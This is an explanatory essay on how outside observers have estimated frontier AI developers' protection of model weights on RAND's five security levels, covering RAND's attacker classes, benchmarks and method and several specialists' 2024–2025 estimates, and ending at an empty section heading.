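# Outside estimates of how well frontier AI developers protect their model weights

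## The five security levels and what it means to place a developer on them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the limits its developer puts on it. Since 2024, security specialists, forecasters and policy writers have tried to estimate how well frontier developers (the companies that train models at or near the most capable of their time) protect their weights from theft. They usually use a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop through 2027, put companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and allowed that Google might be at level 3. The meaning of such an estimate depends on how RAND defined the levels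 and on which of two readings of a level the author has in mind.

### Why stolen weights matter

Training is the expensive part of making a model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training, as well as the data collection and the research. The thief still needs computers to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

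A thief can also use stolen weights immediately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report, contrasts them with stolen research ideas, which are useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to train a model. A developer can't take back a leaked copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

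Securing a model's weights is a separate problem from making the model behave well. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and watch for accounts that misuse the service. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy, and a thief can train the copy further to change how it responds. A model that behaves well in the public product may therefore be dangerous once stolen. Securing the weights does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model through the ordinary interface. RAND left that kind of misuse out of its scope, along with sabotage of the model and the security of training data and source code. It also excluded models whose weights the developer has published, because those weights are already publicly available.

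RAND chose to focus on weights partly because it thought them easier to protect than a company's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but frontier weights run to terabytes, and most people who work with a model don't need to read the whole file. One safeguard in the report is a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour to its users. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years. RAND warned that a compressed or partial copy might still be worth having, and advised setting such limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller. Copying a file one-tenth the size would still take more than 28 years. However, a commercial model has to stay online for its customers, which limits how far a company can isolate it.

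### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and starting access behind each one. Security level *n* (SL1 to SL5) is the security a system needs to withstand class OC*n*. RAND published the attacker definitions as a figure, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce in full and Dean reproduces in shortened form.

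| Class | Typical attackers | Upper bound on one operation | Starting position | System at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the organisation | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
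| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Major infrastructure and no access; or an insider with fewer resources and real access | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4 | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people of varied professions, one year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
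| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations |

The figures are upper limits. RAND defined each class as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the stated team, and described the classes as thresholds along a continuum. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. So the gap between SL2 and SL3, the subject of much of the argument about AI developers, is one of the two widest on the scale, at least by budget.

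OC3 also covers two different kinds of attacker, a ten-person criminal group with no inside access and a senior researcher who already has it. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable level of investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap.

OC4 is not an extreme case, because under RAND's definition the top cyber-capable nations can run operations of this size more than 100 times a year. Dean's shortened table instead gives this figure as the number of operations carried out worldwide. RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of what OC4 attackers try, but describes the equivalent claim for SL5 only as plausible.

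### How RAND built the scale

The main source was interviews with 32 experts, though the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Six were government security specialists, six were prominent figures in the information security industry, four were independent AI experts with past experience at frontier AI companies, and two were specialists in insider threats. The other 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight as senior security staff and six in other senior posts. Interviewing staff from the kind of company the scale would later measure gave RAND access to people who knew the systems, but it also means the benchmarks partly reflect what company staff regarded as reasonable.

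Working from the interviews and published sources, RAND listed 38 "attack vectors", distinct routes by which someone might get closer to the weights. A route made the list if RAND found evidence that attackers had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public. The 38 fall into nine categories:

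- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence

The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it falls well short of stealing them. Each score is for the attacker in the class who is best at that route, against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences.

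The scores are less precise than a five-point table suggests. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. It overrode experts who called a route infeasible when documented cases showed it was possible. Experts agreed much more closely on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5.

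To turn the scores into levels RAND used a simple rule. Write *f(v, k)* for the score of route *v* against attacker class *k*. Safeguards against *v* then belong to the lowest level at which the score exceeds 1:

*L(v)* = min { *k* : *f(v, k)* > 1 }

For instance, two of the routes in the human intelligence category score 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 across the five classes, so the rule puts safeguards against them at SL3. Two others score 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, so safeguards against them start at SL4. The text of RAND's report lists eight routes as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for states, but a summary figure in the report puts the number at "about a dozen".

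A score of 1 still leaves some chance that an attack succeeds, and RAND cautioned that many attempts raise the overall odds. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of success, tried ten times independently, works at least once about 65 per cent of the time. RAND used the rule only as a starting point, then adjusted the lists over repeated rounds with the experts to allow for how safeguards interact and for the need to have backups when one fails. The method it describes has no step in which anyone attacks a system built to one of the lists, so the claim that a given set of safeguards stops a given class of attacker rests entirely on expert judgement.

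### What each step up adds

RAND drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimated a system would need, at minimum, to meet that level's goal. The benchmarks are cumulative, so the SL3 benchmark includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

SL1 is roughly the security an organisation gets by using mainstream cloud services with sensible settings. It includes logged access to the weights, a second login factor such as a text message or an app, and an internal security review at least once a year. RAND thought this sufficient only against the most trivial attackers.

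SL2 mostly requires ordinary good security practice, applied without gaps. The weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops. Anyone with access to them logs in with a physical security key, an accredited outside firm tests the defences, and qualified staff are on call around the clock. Researchers may still make untracked copies on the internal network, provided the company either blocks copies that break the SL2 rules or regularly searches for them. The whole relevant development team may also have access, and the threat model excludes insiders. RAND acknowledged this omission and called insiders "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". A company could meet the entire SL2 benchmark and still have little to stop a determined employee from stealing the weights.

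SL3 adds protection against insiders, which changes how researchers work. Even authorised staff may no longer read the weights directly. They must use an interface designed to make copying hard, or work in a sealed room on an isolated network. RAND's limits are 100 people with flexible but output-limited access, 50 with access on the isolated network, and 20 able to make copies. Changes to sensitive code need two people's approval. The company screens its employees and runs a formal insider threat programme, and its security team has at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger. RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, break these access rules because they give full access to the weights. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access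 falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

RAND's benchmark also introduces independent security layers at SL3, with two at that level, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises because stronger attackers hold more undisclosed software flaws, and so can be expected to get through any single barrier. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer were completely broken. In testing, the failure of any one layer counts as a failure of the whole system.

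At SL4, software controls are no longer enough at the critical points, so the company has to build the limits into hardware. It keeps the weights on physically separate machines and uses cables or devices with limited capacity to cap the total data that can leave across all connections. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these requirements. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have direct experience with state-level attackers, and it can veto product decisions.

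SL5 means near-total isolation of the weights, armed guards, no one working alone with the system, and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. For models in commercial use, RAND wanted specialised tamper-proof devices that can run a model but never output its weights, and knew of no existing implementation. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. A later RAND proposal, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, covers only running models, in sealed sites with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It argues that builders can do this today with proven technology, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Such a site would not bring a company to SL5 on its own, because the company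 also has to protect the copies it trains and does research on.

The experts largely agreed on the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. There is therefore more agreement about the levels people use for today's developers, and claims about what would stop a major state are much less certain.

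### An outcome or a checklist

RAND defines security levels by outcome, so a system is at SL3 if it can likely thwart OC3 attackers, whatever safeguards it uses. RAND's benchmarks instead list safeguards, and a system matches SL3 if it has the ones listed for that level. RAND linked the definitions and benchmarks loosely, and stressed that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine the two, describing each level as a set of measures sufficient against the matching class of attackers.

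Dean takes the outcome reading and quantifies it. On his variant, a developer has reached "weights security level" (WSL) 3 if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an OC3 attempt to steal frontier weights in under two months. RAND's definition uses "likely", without a percentage or a deadline. The deadline matters because an OC4 operation in RAND's sense can run for a year. On a strict reading, a theft that took five months would count against the RAND level but not against Dean's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use the abbreviation WSL, but for RAND's original 2024 levels.

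A developer can do well on one reading and badly on the other. If a company has every SL3 safeguard around its main store of weights but a researcher has left a second copy on a poorly guarded server, the checklist for the main store is complete and the weights are still easy to steal. RAND gives nearly this example. RAND also accepted that a company might reach the same protection by somewhat different means, so a missing safeguard is only weak evidence of poor protection. RAND's scores estimated what attackers could do in 2024, and attackers improve, so the same safeguards may provide a lower level of protection after several years.

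Someone with access to a company can check its safeguards against a list, but nobody can directly observe whether those safeguards are enough to prevent theft unless a theft succeeds and comes to light. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An absence of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that a developer has reached a high security level.

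RAND defined the security levels for a system, and considered five environments in which a company has to protect its weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installation at another organisation's site. RAND's main chapters place no named developer on the scale. An estimate for a whole company has to cover all these environments with one rating. Since a thief needs only one copy, it is sensible to use the rating of the worst-protected environment that holds a full copy of the weights. People who give estimates seldom spell this out.

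If a developer is said to be "between SL2 and SL3", and this is meant as a claim about outcomes, the developer would probably stop most lone professionals with a few weeks and $10,000 but can't be relied on to stop everything in OC3. Companies that fit this description can differ in which attacks they would stop. One might hold off an outside crew of five with $100,000 but fail against a crew of ten with $1 million. Another might withstand the larger crew but be unable to stop one of its own researchers. In either case there is no good reason to expect a standard state operation to fail, though that doesn't mean one would succeed. An author may also use the phrase to express their own uncertainty or to describe a range across companies, as when Dean distinguishes the start-ups from Google.

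On the checklist, "between SL2 and SL3" means that the company has all the safeguards of SL1 and SL2 and some of those that SL3 adds. It might, for example, have two-person approval for sensitive code and a large security team, but still let hundreds of researchers read the weights directly. A strict count does not allow in-between levels because the benchmarks are cumulative. A company with most of the SL3 safeguards is at SL2, and one that lacks a single SL2 safeguard is at SL1. Anyone who gives an in-between figure is judging how much each safeguard matters, and RAND's experts agreed less about that than about which safeguards belong on the list.

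## What RAND's 2024 report says about developers' actual security

RAND's 2024 report is the source of the scale, but not of the estimate that the leading developers are at SL2 to SL3. RAND gave no level to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any other developer anywhere in the report, including the appendices. It did make some general remarks about what frontier companies had and had not done by the spring of 2024. Those remarks support a rough upper limit on the developers' security at that time, but hardly any lower limit.

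### Where AI companies appear in the report

RAND named several developers as examples in its argument about how hard security is, but did not say how well any of them now protects its weights. It cited OpenAI and Anthropic for their published safety policies, and Meta and Mistral for the leaks of their models. It listed Google and Microsoft, alongside US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme, as organisations that had invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

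RAND did assign a level to one type of company. It assumed that the average technology company was at SL1, so that its experts would all score each attack against the same target. It gave no evidence for this assumption and did not say that frontier developers resemble the average technology company.

### What RAND said about current practice

The most favourable remark comes at the end of the chapter on security levels. According to RAND, many of the experts understood that many organisations, including some outside frontier AI, already had many of the safeguards in the report, especially at the lower levels. RAND gives no company names, numbers or list of safeguards here, so the remark could equally describe a developer that meets the SL2 benchmark or one that has most of the SL2 safeguards but lacks a few.

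A developer could easily miss a few of the SL2 requirements. RAND described the main concern at that level as making sure that no "blind spots" remain. For example, the benchmark requires staff to install security updates within 7 days on personal devices and 21 days on production systems, and the company must cut off access for anything that misses the deadline. It also forbids copying the weights into an ordinary file on an ordinary file system. So the experts' remark can't establish that any particular developer had reached SL2.

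The less favourable remark is in the summary, where RAND listed eight urgent priorities and described them as "not yet comprehensively implemented in frontier AI organizations". RAND came no closer to describing the developers' actual security. It gave no source for the statement, which presumably rests on the interviews. It also did not match the eight priorities to security levels, but most of them appear in its benchmarks, so matching them is fairly simple.

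| Urgent priority | Where the benchmarks require it |
|---|---|
| A security plan built on a full threat model for weight theft | No exact counterpart; SL3 requires a log of known security risks |
| All copies of the weights on a few controlled, monitored systems | SL2 in the overview, SL3 in the detailed list |
| Fewer people with access to the weights | SL3 |
| Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy out | SL3 |
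| Insider threat programmes | SL3 |
| Several layers of defence | SL3 (two independent layers), with more at SL4 and SL5 |
| Outside testers who can realistically imitate the relevant attackers | SL3; SL2 requires a more basic outside review |
| Confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of the chip | SL4, "when available" |

Most of the priorities are measures that separate SL3 from SL2, which suggests that frontier developers were generally below the SL3 benchmark in the spring of 2024. This is not proof, because RAND's wording could mean that every developer lacked something on the list, or only that the industry as a whole had not finished implementing it. Even if every developer lacked something, the best of them may have lacked only confidential computing, which RAND did not require below SL4.

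RAND says that many existing workflows break the SL3 access rules, which supports the stricter reading. A developer whose researchers still worked that way on its frontier models was not at SL3, regardless of its other security measures.

The second row of the table also reflects an inconsistency in the report. RAND's overview of SL2 calls it critical to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. The detailed SL2 list does not require this and allows untracked copies, and central management of storage first appears in the detailed list for SL3. A developer that had not centralised its copies in 2024 might therefore have been rated below SL2 or only below SL3, depending on which passage the rater used.

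These remarks went out of date quickly. RAND (2024) announced the report in a newsletter on 30 May 2024, and RAND thought companies could complete most of the eight priorities within about a year if they tried. A developer that started at once could therefore have closed most of those gaps by mid-2025. It would not necessarily have reached SL3 by then, because the full benchmark is much longer than the list of priorities. The benchmark includes frequent sweeps of the premises for intruders (RAND suggested hourly), routine searches for unauthorised devices, and extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights. It also requires every supplier that could access sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. RAND also wanted companies to adopt the measures in a US defence certification that the government had not finished writing.

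RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024, which implies that no developer had reached it. It did not say the same of SL4, but several of the necessary parts were missing or immature, so a company that wanted SL4 would have had to build much of it. Confidential computing on AI chips did not yet protect against physical attacks. SL4 also requires source-code audits of all hardware, and RAND described network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap. It thought popular machine learning software would probably fail the required security review because it depends on so much other code.

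The same problem with AI software also affects the lower levels. RAND considered the core software for AI less secure than most software engineers are used to, and blamed fast development and unaudited components. For example, attackers exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, to compromise models and steal computing power. A developer with excellent passwords, guards and logging could still share this weakness with the rest of the industry.

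RAND also warned in its preface that, if AI systems rapidly become more capable over the next few years, sufficient security will take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". It did not say how much investment it expected or which security level would be sufficient, and it acknowledged a lively debate about whether some models need securing at all. It thought defences against the most capable attackers might take about five years to develop and deploy, and was unsure whether companies would start without being pressed. The warning is good evidence that RAND expected companies to underinvest relative to what they might need, but it doesn't show whether a given company was at SL2 or SL3.

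### Why RAND gave no ratings

RAND did not say outright why it left out company ratings, but its research method largely explains the omission. An appendix lists the questions for the first round of interviews. RAND asked experts which attacks developers should worry about, which safeguards deserved priority, where the trade-offs lay and whom else to interview. The question closest to current practice was about threats that AI companies underappreciated or did not sufficiently secure against. No question asked experts to rate their employer or any other company. RAND called the list informal and varied the wording, so the subject may well have come up, but there is no sign that it collected ratings systematically.

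Many of the people who could have rated companies' security had strong reasons not to. The 14 interviewees from frontier companies knew their own company's defences better than outsiders could, and had the most to lose by describing them. RAND accepted that companies have information about their security that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". It thanked 18 experts by name, along with others who had not chosen to be named. Publishing a level for a named company might have revealed what its staff had told RAND in confidence.

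Under RAND's benchmarks, a developer also tends to become harder to rate from outside as it improves its security. At SL3, a company places decoys to catch intruders, and most employees are not supposed to know where the decoys are. At SL4, it has to treat important details of its weight security as sensitive and discuss them only in secure locations, so a company that published every detail of its defences would fail part of the benchmark.

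RAND also called deciding which real systems meet which level "challenging and even controversial", because systems differ, specialists disagree and the field keeps changing. But it thought a company could use the benchmarks to judge roughly whether it had reached a level, and to see whether it consistently fell short of what experts expected or had achieved the same protection another way. Making that distinction requires access to the company's systems, which outside estimators lack.

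### How the experts' disagreements would affect a rating

RAND's experts would not all have given a company the same security level, even with full access to it. They agreed on which measures belong in SL1 and SL2, but at SL3 some wanted the whole benchmark slightly stricter, some wanted it slightly looser, and others would have added or removed a few measures.

A company that gives 90 people flexible access to its weights, through a server that limits how much data they can take out, would satisfy RAND's SL3 rule, which allows up to 100 such people. Experts who thought weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens would reject this arrangement. Experts also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard that would barely inconvenience legitimate users, while others thought they didn't work and would severely harm legitimate work. An expert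 in the second group would have little reason to consider this company protected against its own researchers.

Insider threats also complicate the comparison between SL2 and SL3, because much of what SL3 adds is protection against insiders. Experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve a lot of effort, but their estimates varied widely for attacks that work through people, such as bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job. Their estimates for ordinary hacking varied relatively little, so a rating of a company's resistance to outside hackers is more reliable than a rating of its resistance to a bribed employee.

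The experts disagreed most about whether the SL3 benchmark, or anything else, could stop a major state. Much of this disagreement is probably about how many "zero-days" a state has, meaning software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so can't have fixed. RAND explained that software monitoring and a modest number of defensive layers can work against an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with 50. The experts were especially divided over whether states have direct access to zero-days in bulk.

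RAND thought capable states probably have a large stock of zero-days. It cited a Chinese law that requires people who discover such flaws to report them to the state before telling the company responsible, and an earlier RAND study in which the median flaw stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after an exploit developer found it. Someone who doubts this could reasonably think SL3's two independent layers will hold, while someone who accepts it, and also considers bribery, armed break-ins and tampered equipment, may well conclude that no company could keep such a state out. Isolating networks from the internet isn't a complete defense either. One expert told RAND that tests detect unintended communication about 300 times a year on classified networks meant to be cut off from the internet.

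Specialists can interpret an estimate of SL2 to SL3 differently. Two of them could agree that a developer has most of the SL3 safeguards but disagree completely about whether a major state could steal its weights. One might think the developer has nearly finished securing them, while the other thinks that would take several more years and a great deal of new hardware.

Experts also disagreed about how feasible model extraction is, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". In this attack, someone sends a model many queries and works out the weights from its answers. If it is easy, any developer that sells access to its model is exposed, no matter how well it guards the stored file. RAND cited researchers who had recovered one component of several OpenAI models using only ordinary customer access. This shows that some extraction is possible, but it doesn't settle the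 dispute because one component is far from a whole model.

RAND also found that some senior security specialists did not know about certain tools, especially those that well-funded states use, or assumed they were infeasible. People inside a company may therefore overrate its defences in good faith. Access to internal information improves a rating only if the rater also knows what attackers can do.

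### RAND's later remarks, from 2026

Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, and a co-author also worked on the 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on algorithmic insights, the research ideas and techniques that make models cheaper or better. These insights are valuable because, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five classes of attacker and identified 44 routes of attack.

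They say the measures at the lower levels match industry best practices that "most frontier AI developers might already be implementing". This is slightly more specific than the 2024 remark because it is about frontier developers rather than organisations in general, but "might" makes it a guess. They also describe ISL1 and ISL2 as basic hygiene that most organisations handling sensitive AI techniques could put in place quickly. They add that frontier developers can probably begin on the steps up to ISL3 today, which suggests they did not think every developer had already taken those steps.

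These remarks shouldn't be converted into a level for model weights. An insight level adds requirements on top of suitable protection for the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave the example of a company that aims for level 4 on weights but stays at ISL2 on insights, which they thought could be reasonable if the company judged its weights to be the more likely target.

Insights are also probably less safe than weights at the same company. Participants in the 2026 study rated threats that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, while experts in the 2024 study gave bribery the lowest possible score for amateurs and lone professionals. The difference makes sense because an employee can give away an idea in conversation. A security estimate that covers both insights and weights will therefore be lower than one that covers only weights.

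### How the figure comes to carry RAND's name

Some people probably credit RAND with the estimate simply because "SL2" is RAND's term. The way writers present the figure can strengthen that impression. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states in its summary, without attribution, that most AI labs are "only at Security Level 2-3". The next point says that reaching level 5 might take five years, which is close to RAND's own example. A reader who finds support for the five years in RAND's report may assume that the labs' current level comes from there too.

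In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker recommends the RAND report and explains its levels, then separately gives a personal estimate of roughly SL2 to SL3, warning that it is "not publicly stated anywhere". A listener could easily remember the report and the estimate but forget the warning.

The misattribution matters because it changes how much evidence there seems to be. If RAND had rated the developers, the rating could have drawn on interviews with 14 senior people at frontier companies and on workshops where experts challenged each other's scores. A specialist's personal estimate might be just as accurate, but its reliability depends on what the specialist has seen and how recently. Crediting RAND also hides the date, because a figure from a later talk describes the developers as the speaker saw them at the time, not as they were in the spring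 of 2024.

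## Estimates by security specialists and policy writers, 2024 and 2025

Jeffrey Ladish said in a February 2024 talk that most AI developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, which he called his "informed guess". He runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people could misuse AI systems, and worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. An edited transcript of the talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, came out about five months later. An automatically generated comment on the transcript presents the estimate as fact.

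Ladish explained the figure in terms of attackers, which is the outcome reading of the scale. He thought most developers were fairly safe from opportunistic attacks such as ransomware and mass phishing. He thought they were not fully safe from well-resourced non-state attackers, though he expected this to vary quite a bit between companies. He also thought that moderately resourced state attacks would succeed, as would a top state's priority operations. His listeners couldn't have checked this against RAND's full lists of safeguards, because RAND had then published only a ten-page interim report.

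His direct knowledge of a developer's defences was about two years old. In 2022 he and one colleague, both part-time, were the only members of Anthropic's security team, and he noted that his remarks on Anthropic reflected an outsider's understanding. By February 2024, he said, the team had grown to a few dozen people and would soon double. If "a few dozen" means 36, Anthropic would have met RAND's SL3 minimum of 5 per cent of headcount with up to 720 employees (36 ÷ 0.05). Staffing is only one of many SL3 benchmarks, but the figure suggests that at least one developer was already meeting some of them.

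The rest of Ladish's support was indirect. He listed the many connected systems a developer runs, including staff computers, email, training clusters and the public service, each of which depends on software that others wrote. He also described Lapsus$, a hacking group he said was not far from a group of teenagers. In 2022 it stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft by tricking people, without using any zero-days. The example shows that large technology companies can fail against the kind of attacker SL3 is supposed to stop, but it is little evidence of how secure OpenAI or Anthropic were. Ladish also said, without giving evidence, that he expected states had already stolen weights and other important secrets from AI companies.

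### Harsher judgments in June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, released a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). In its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that the labs could barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies", amateurs who run hacking tools that other people wrote. Taken literally, this would put the labs at about SL1.

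His most concrete evidence was about Google DeepMind, which he thought perhaps had the best security of any lab. He wrote that DeepMind admitted to being at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. That scale is DeepMind's own, and its numbers don't match RAND's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes level 0 ("status quo") as industry-standard controls, such as two-factor login, basic access control and tests by friendly hackers, and equates level 1 with roughly RAND's SL3. A developer at DeepMind's level 0 is therefore below SL3 and could easily be at SL2. The admission is consistent with Ladish's estimate and doesn't particularly support a lower one.

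Aschenbrenner's most damning details were also mostly about algorithmic secrets. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks, and that companies kept them on web services that are easy to hack. A company could deserve a very low rating for protecting its secrets and a higher one for protecting its weights. He did say that the labs were "miles away" from protecting weights adequately, but he meant protecting them from states, which nobody giving estimates at the time thought the labs could do.

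Five days later, The Washington Times (2024) reported the findings of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies. Gladstone had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other leading developers in an investigation it coordinated with the State Department. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said the practices it found, such as staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work, would really worry security professionals. His brother Edouard, the firm's technology chief, said security was "far lower" at labs without the resources of a Google or a Microsoft. Gladstone did not use RAND's levels and, to protect its sources, would not say which lab had which problem.

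Gladstone had learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. RAND's SL2 benchmark forbids keeping weights on laptops, so a company whose laptops held copies of a frontier model would fail SL2. Gladstone did not specify whether the laptops held frontier models, held small research models, or only connected to a model on a server. The last two practices might be careless but would not settle the company's level.

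Edouard Harris also passed on a second-hand story about a security official at one lab who was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's own had appeared in China. If the story is true, it is a reason to doubt developers' ratings of their own security, since a state that had stolen a model would have little reason to publish it. The State Department told the newspaper that Gladstone's assessment did not represent the government's views and was one of many sources it might consult. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

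### Claims without a stated basis

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made the firmest claim in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The paper proposed that governments gradually tighten the security rules for frontier developers, and Belfield wrote in passing that no companies were meeting SL3. This is compatible with Ladish's guess about "most labs", but it covers all companies and has no hedge. Belfield cited RAND's 2024 report for the definition of the levels but gave no source for the claim about companies. Because the two sentences are next to each other, a reader could easily think the citation covers both.

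He also inferred that the companies could not "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". That follows if SL3 is read as an outcome, but not necessarily if it is read as a checklist.

Belfield's paper went online in July 2025, but its title page is dated September 2024, and it discusses GPT-5 and Claude 4 as models that companies had yet to train and test. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 by May 2025. The claim that the labs were below SL3 therefore applies to 2024, and it shouldn't count as evidence that they were still below it in the summer of 2025.

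Lahav and Nevo, two co-authors of the RAND report, did not rate the labs in their early 2025 talk, *The AI Security Landscape*. To illustrate how people could use the security levels, they imagined a policymaker telling a lab that it is "for example" at SL3 and ought to reach SL5. Nevo said that many of the weaknesses RAND had warned about had still not been sufficiently addressed, and mentioned a critical flaw in Meta's Llama software that let people run malicious code on the servers holding the weights. He did not say how many companies had failed to act, or on which weaknesses.

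*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also gives no current level. The author instead thought that frontier companies were at least several years from even a minimal version of SL5, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not yet exist. Software was another obstacle. The author guessed that a list of all the software researchers use at a frontier lab would be longer than the essay, and that lone developers maintained much of it. A company could write its own replacements, but the author expected these to contain more undiscovered flaws than popular public tools, because fewer people would have used them. These are reasonable grounds for thinking SL5 is far off, but they don't help distinguish a lab at SL2 from one at SL3, since both would be years away from it.

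RAND researchers did another round of interviews between January and March 2025 for *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), speaking to 17 people from the federal government, AI companies and the security industry. They used the security levels to guide the discussion and asked which safeguards the labs found hardest to put in place. They thought security was probably uneven across the industry, but they based this on differences in the companies' published policies and public statements.

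### A higher estimate, and a wider range

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US labs to be able to adopt SL5 within three years. In *Security*, at the end of May 2025, she said that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and that "maybe" some very advanced ones were starting on parts of SL4. She added that some frontier labs still seemed to be "at a much lower security point", but did not name any of them.

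Thiergart described companies working through the levels, which is closer to the checklist reading, and her range runs from well below SL2 to the first SL4 measures. Her estimate is therefore not quite the same as saying that the labs are between SL2 and SL3. The least secure labs matter a great deal if the worry is that some frontier model will leak, because a thief can choose the easiest target.

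Thiergart also said in her talk that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, and that she expected companies to phase this out. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate, because on RAND's checklist a lab that allows this with its frontier models has not finished SL2. She may have meant smaller models or the less secure labs, or she may have been judging overall progress and not treating one missing safeguard as decisive. The second explanation is plausible because people who rate a whole company usually weigh its strengths against its weaknesses.

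Thiergart did not explain how she reached the levels. Later in the talk, she said her informal figures about the labs' staff came from her own assessment after engaging with the companies, and her security estimate probably has the same basis. If so, her contact with the labs was more recent than Ladish's was when he gave his estimate, and she had dealt with more of them. But someone who works with a company's security team mostly learns what that team knows and chooses to share.

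Thiergart's estimate is somewhat higher than Ladish's from 15 months earlier. Security could have improved in that time. Ladish had predicted that commercial incentives might take companies to SL3 and perhaps a few to SL4, and RAND thought companies could complete most of its urgent priorities within about a year. But two people can also rate the same company differently, and neither Ladish nor Thiergart published a second estimate in this period that would show which explanation is right. The AI 2027 forecast, published shortly before Thiergart's talk, put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, so there was no consensus on the higher figure even in 2025.

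### Ratings of individual companies

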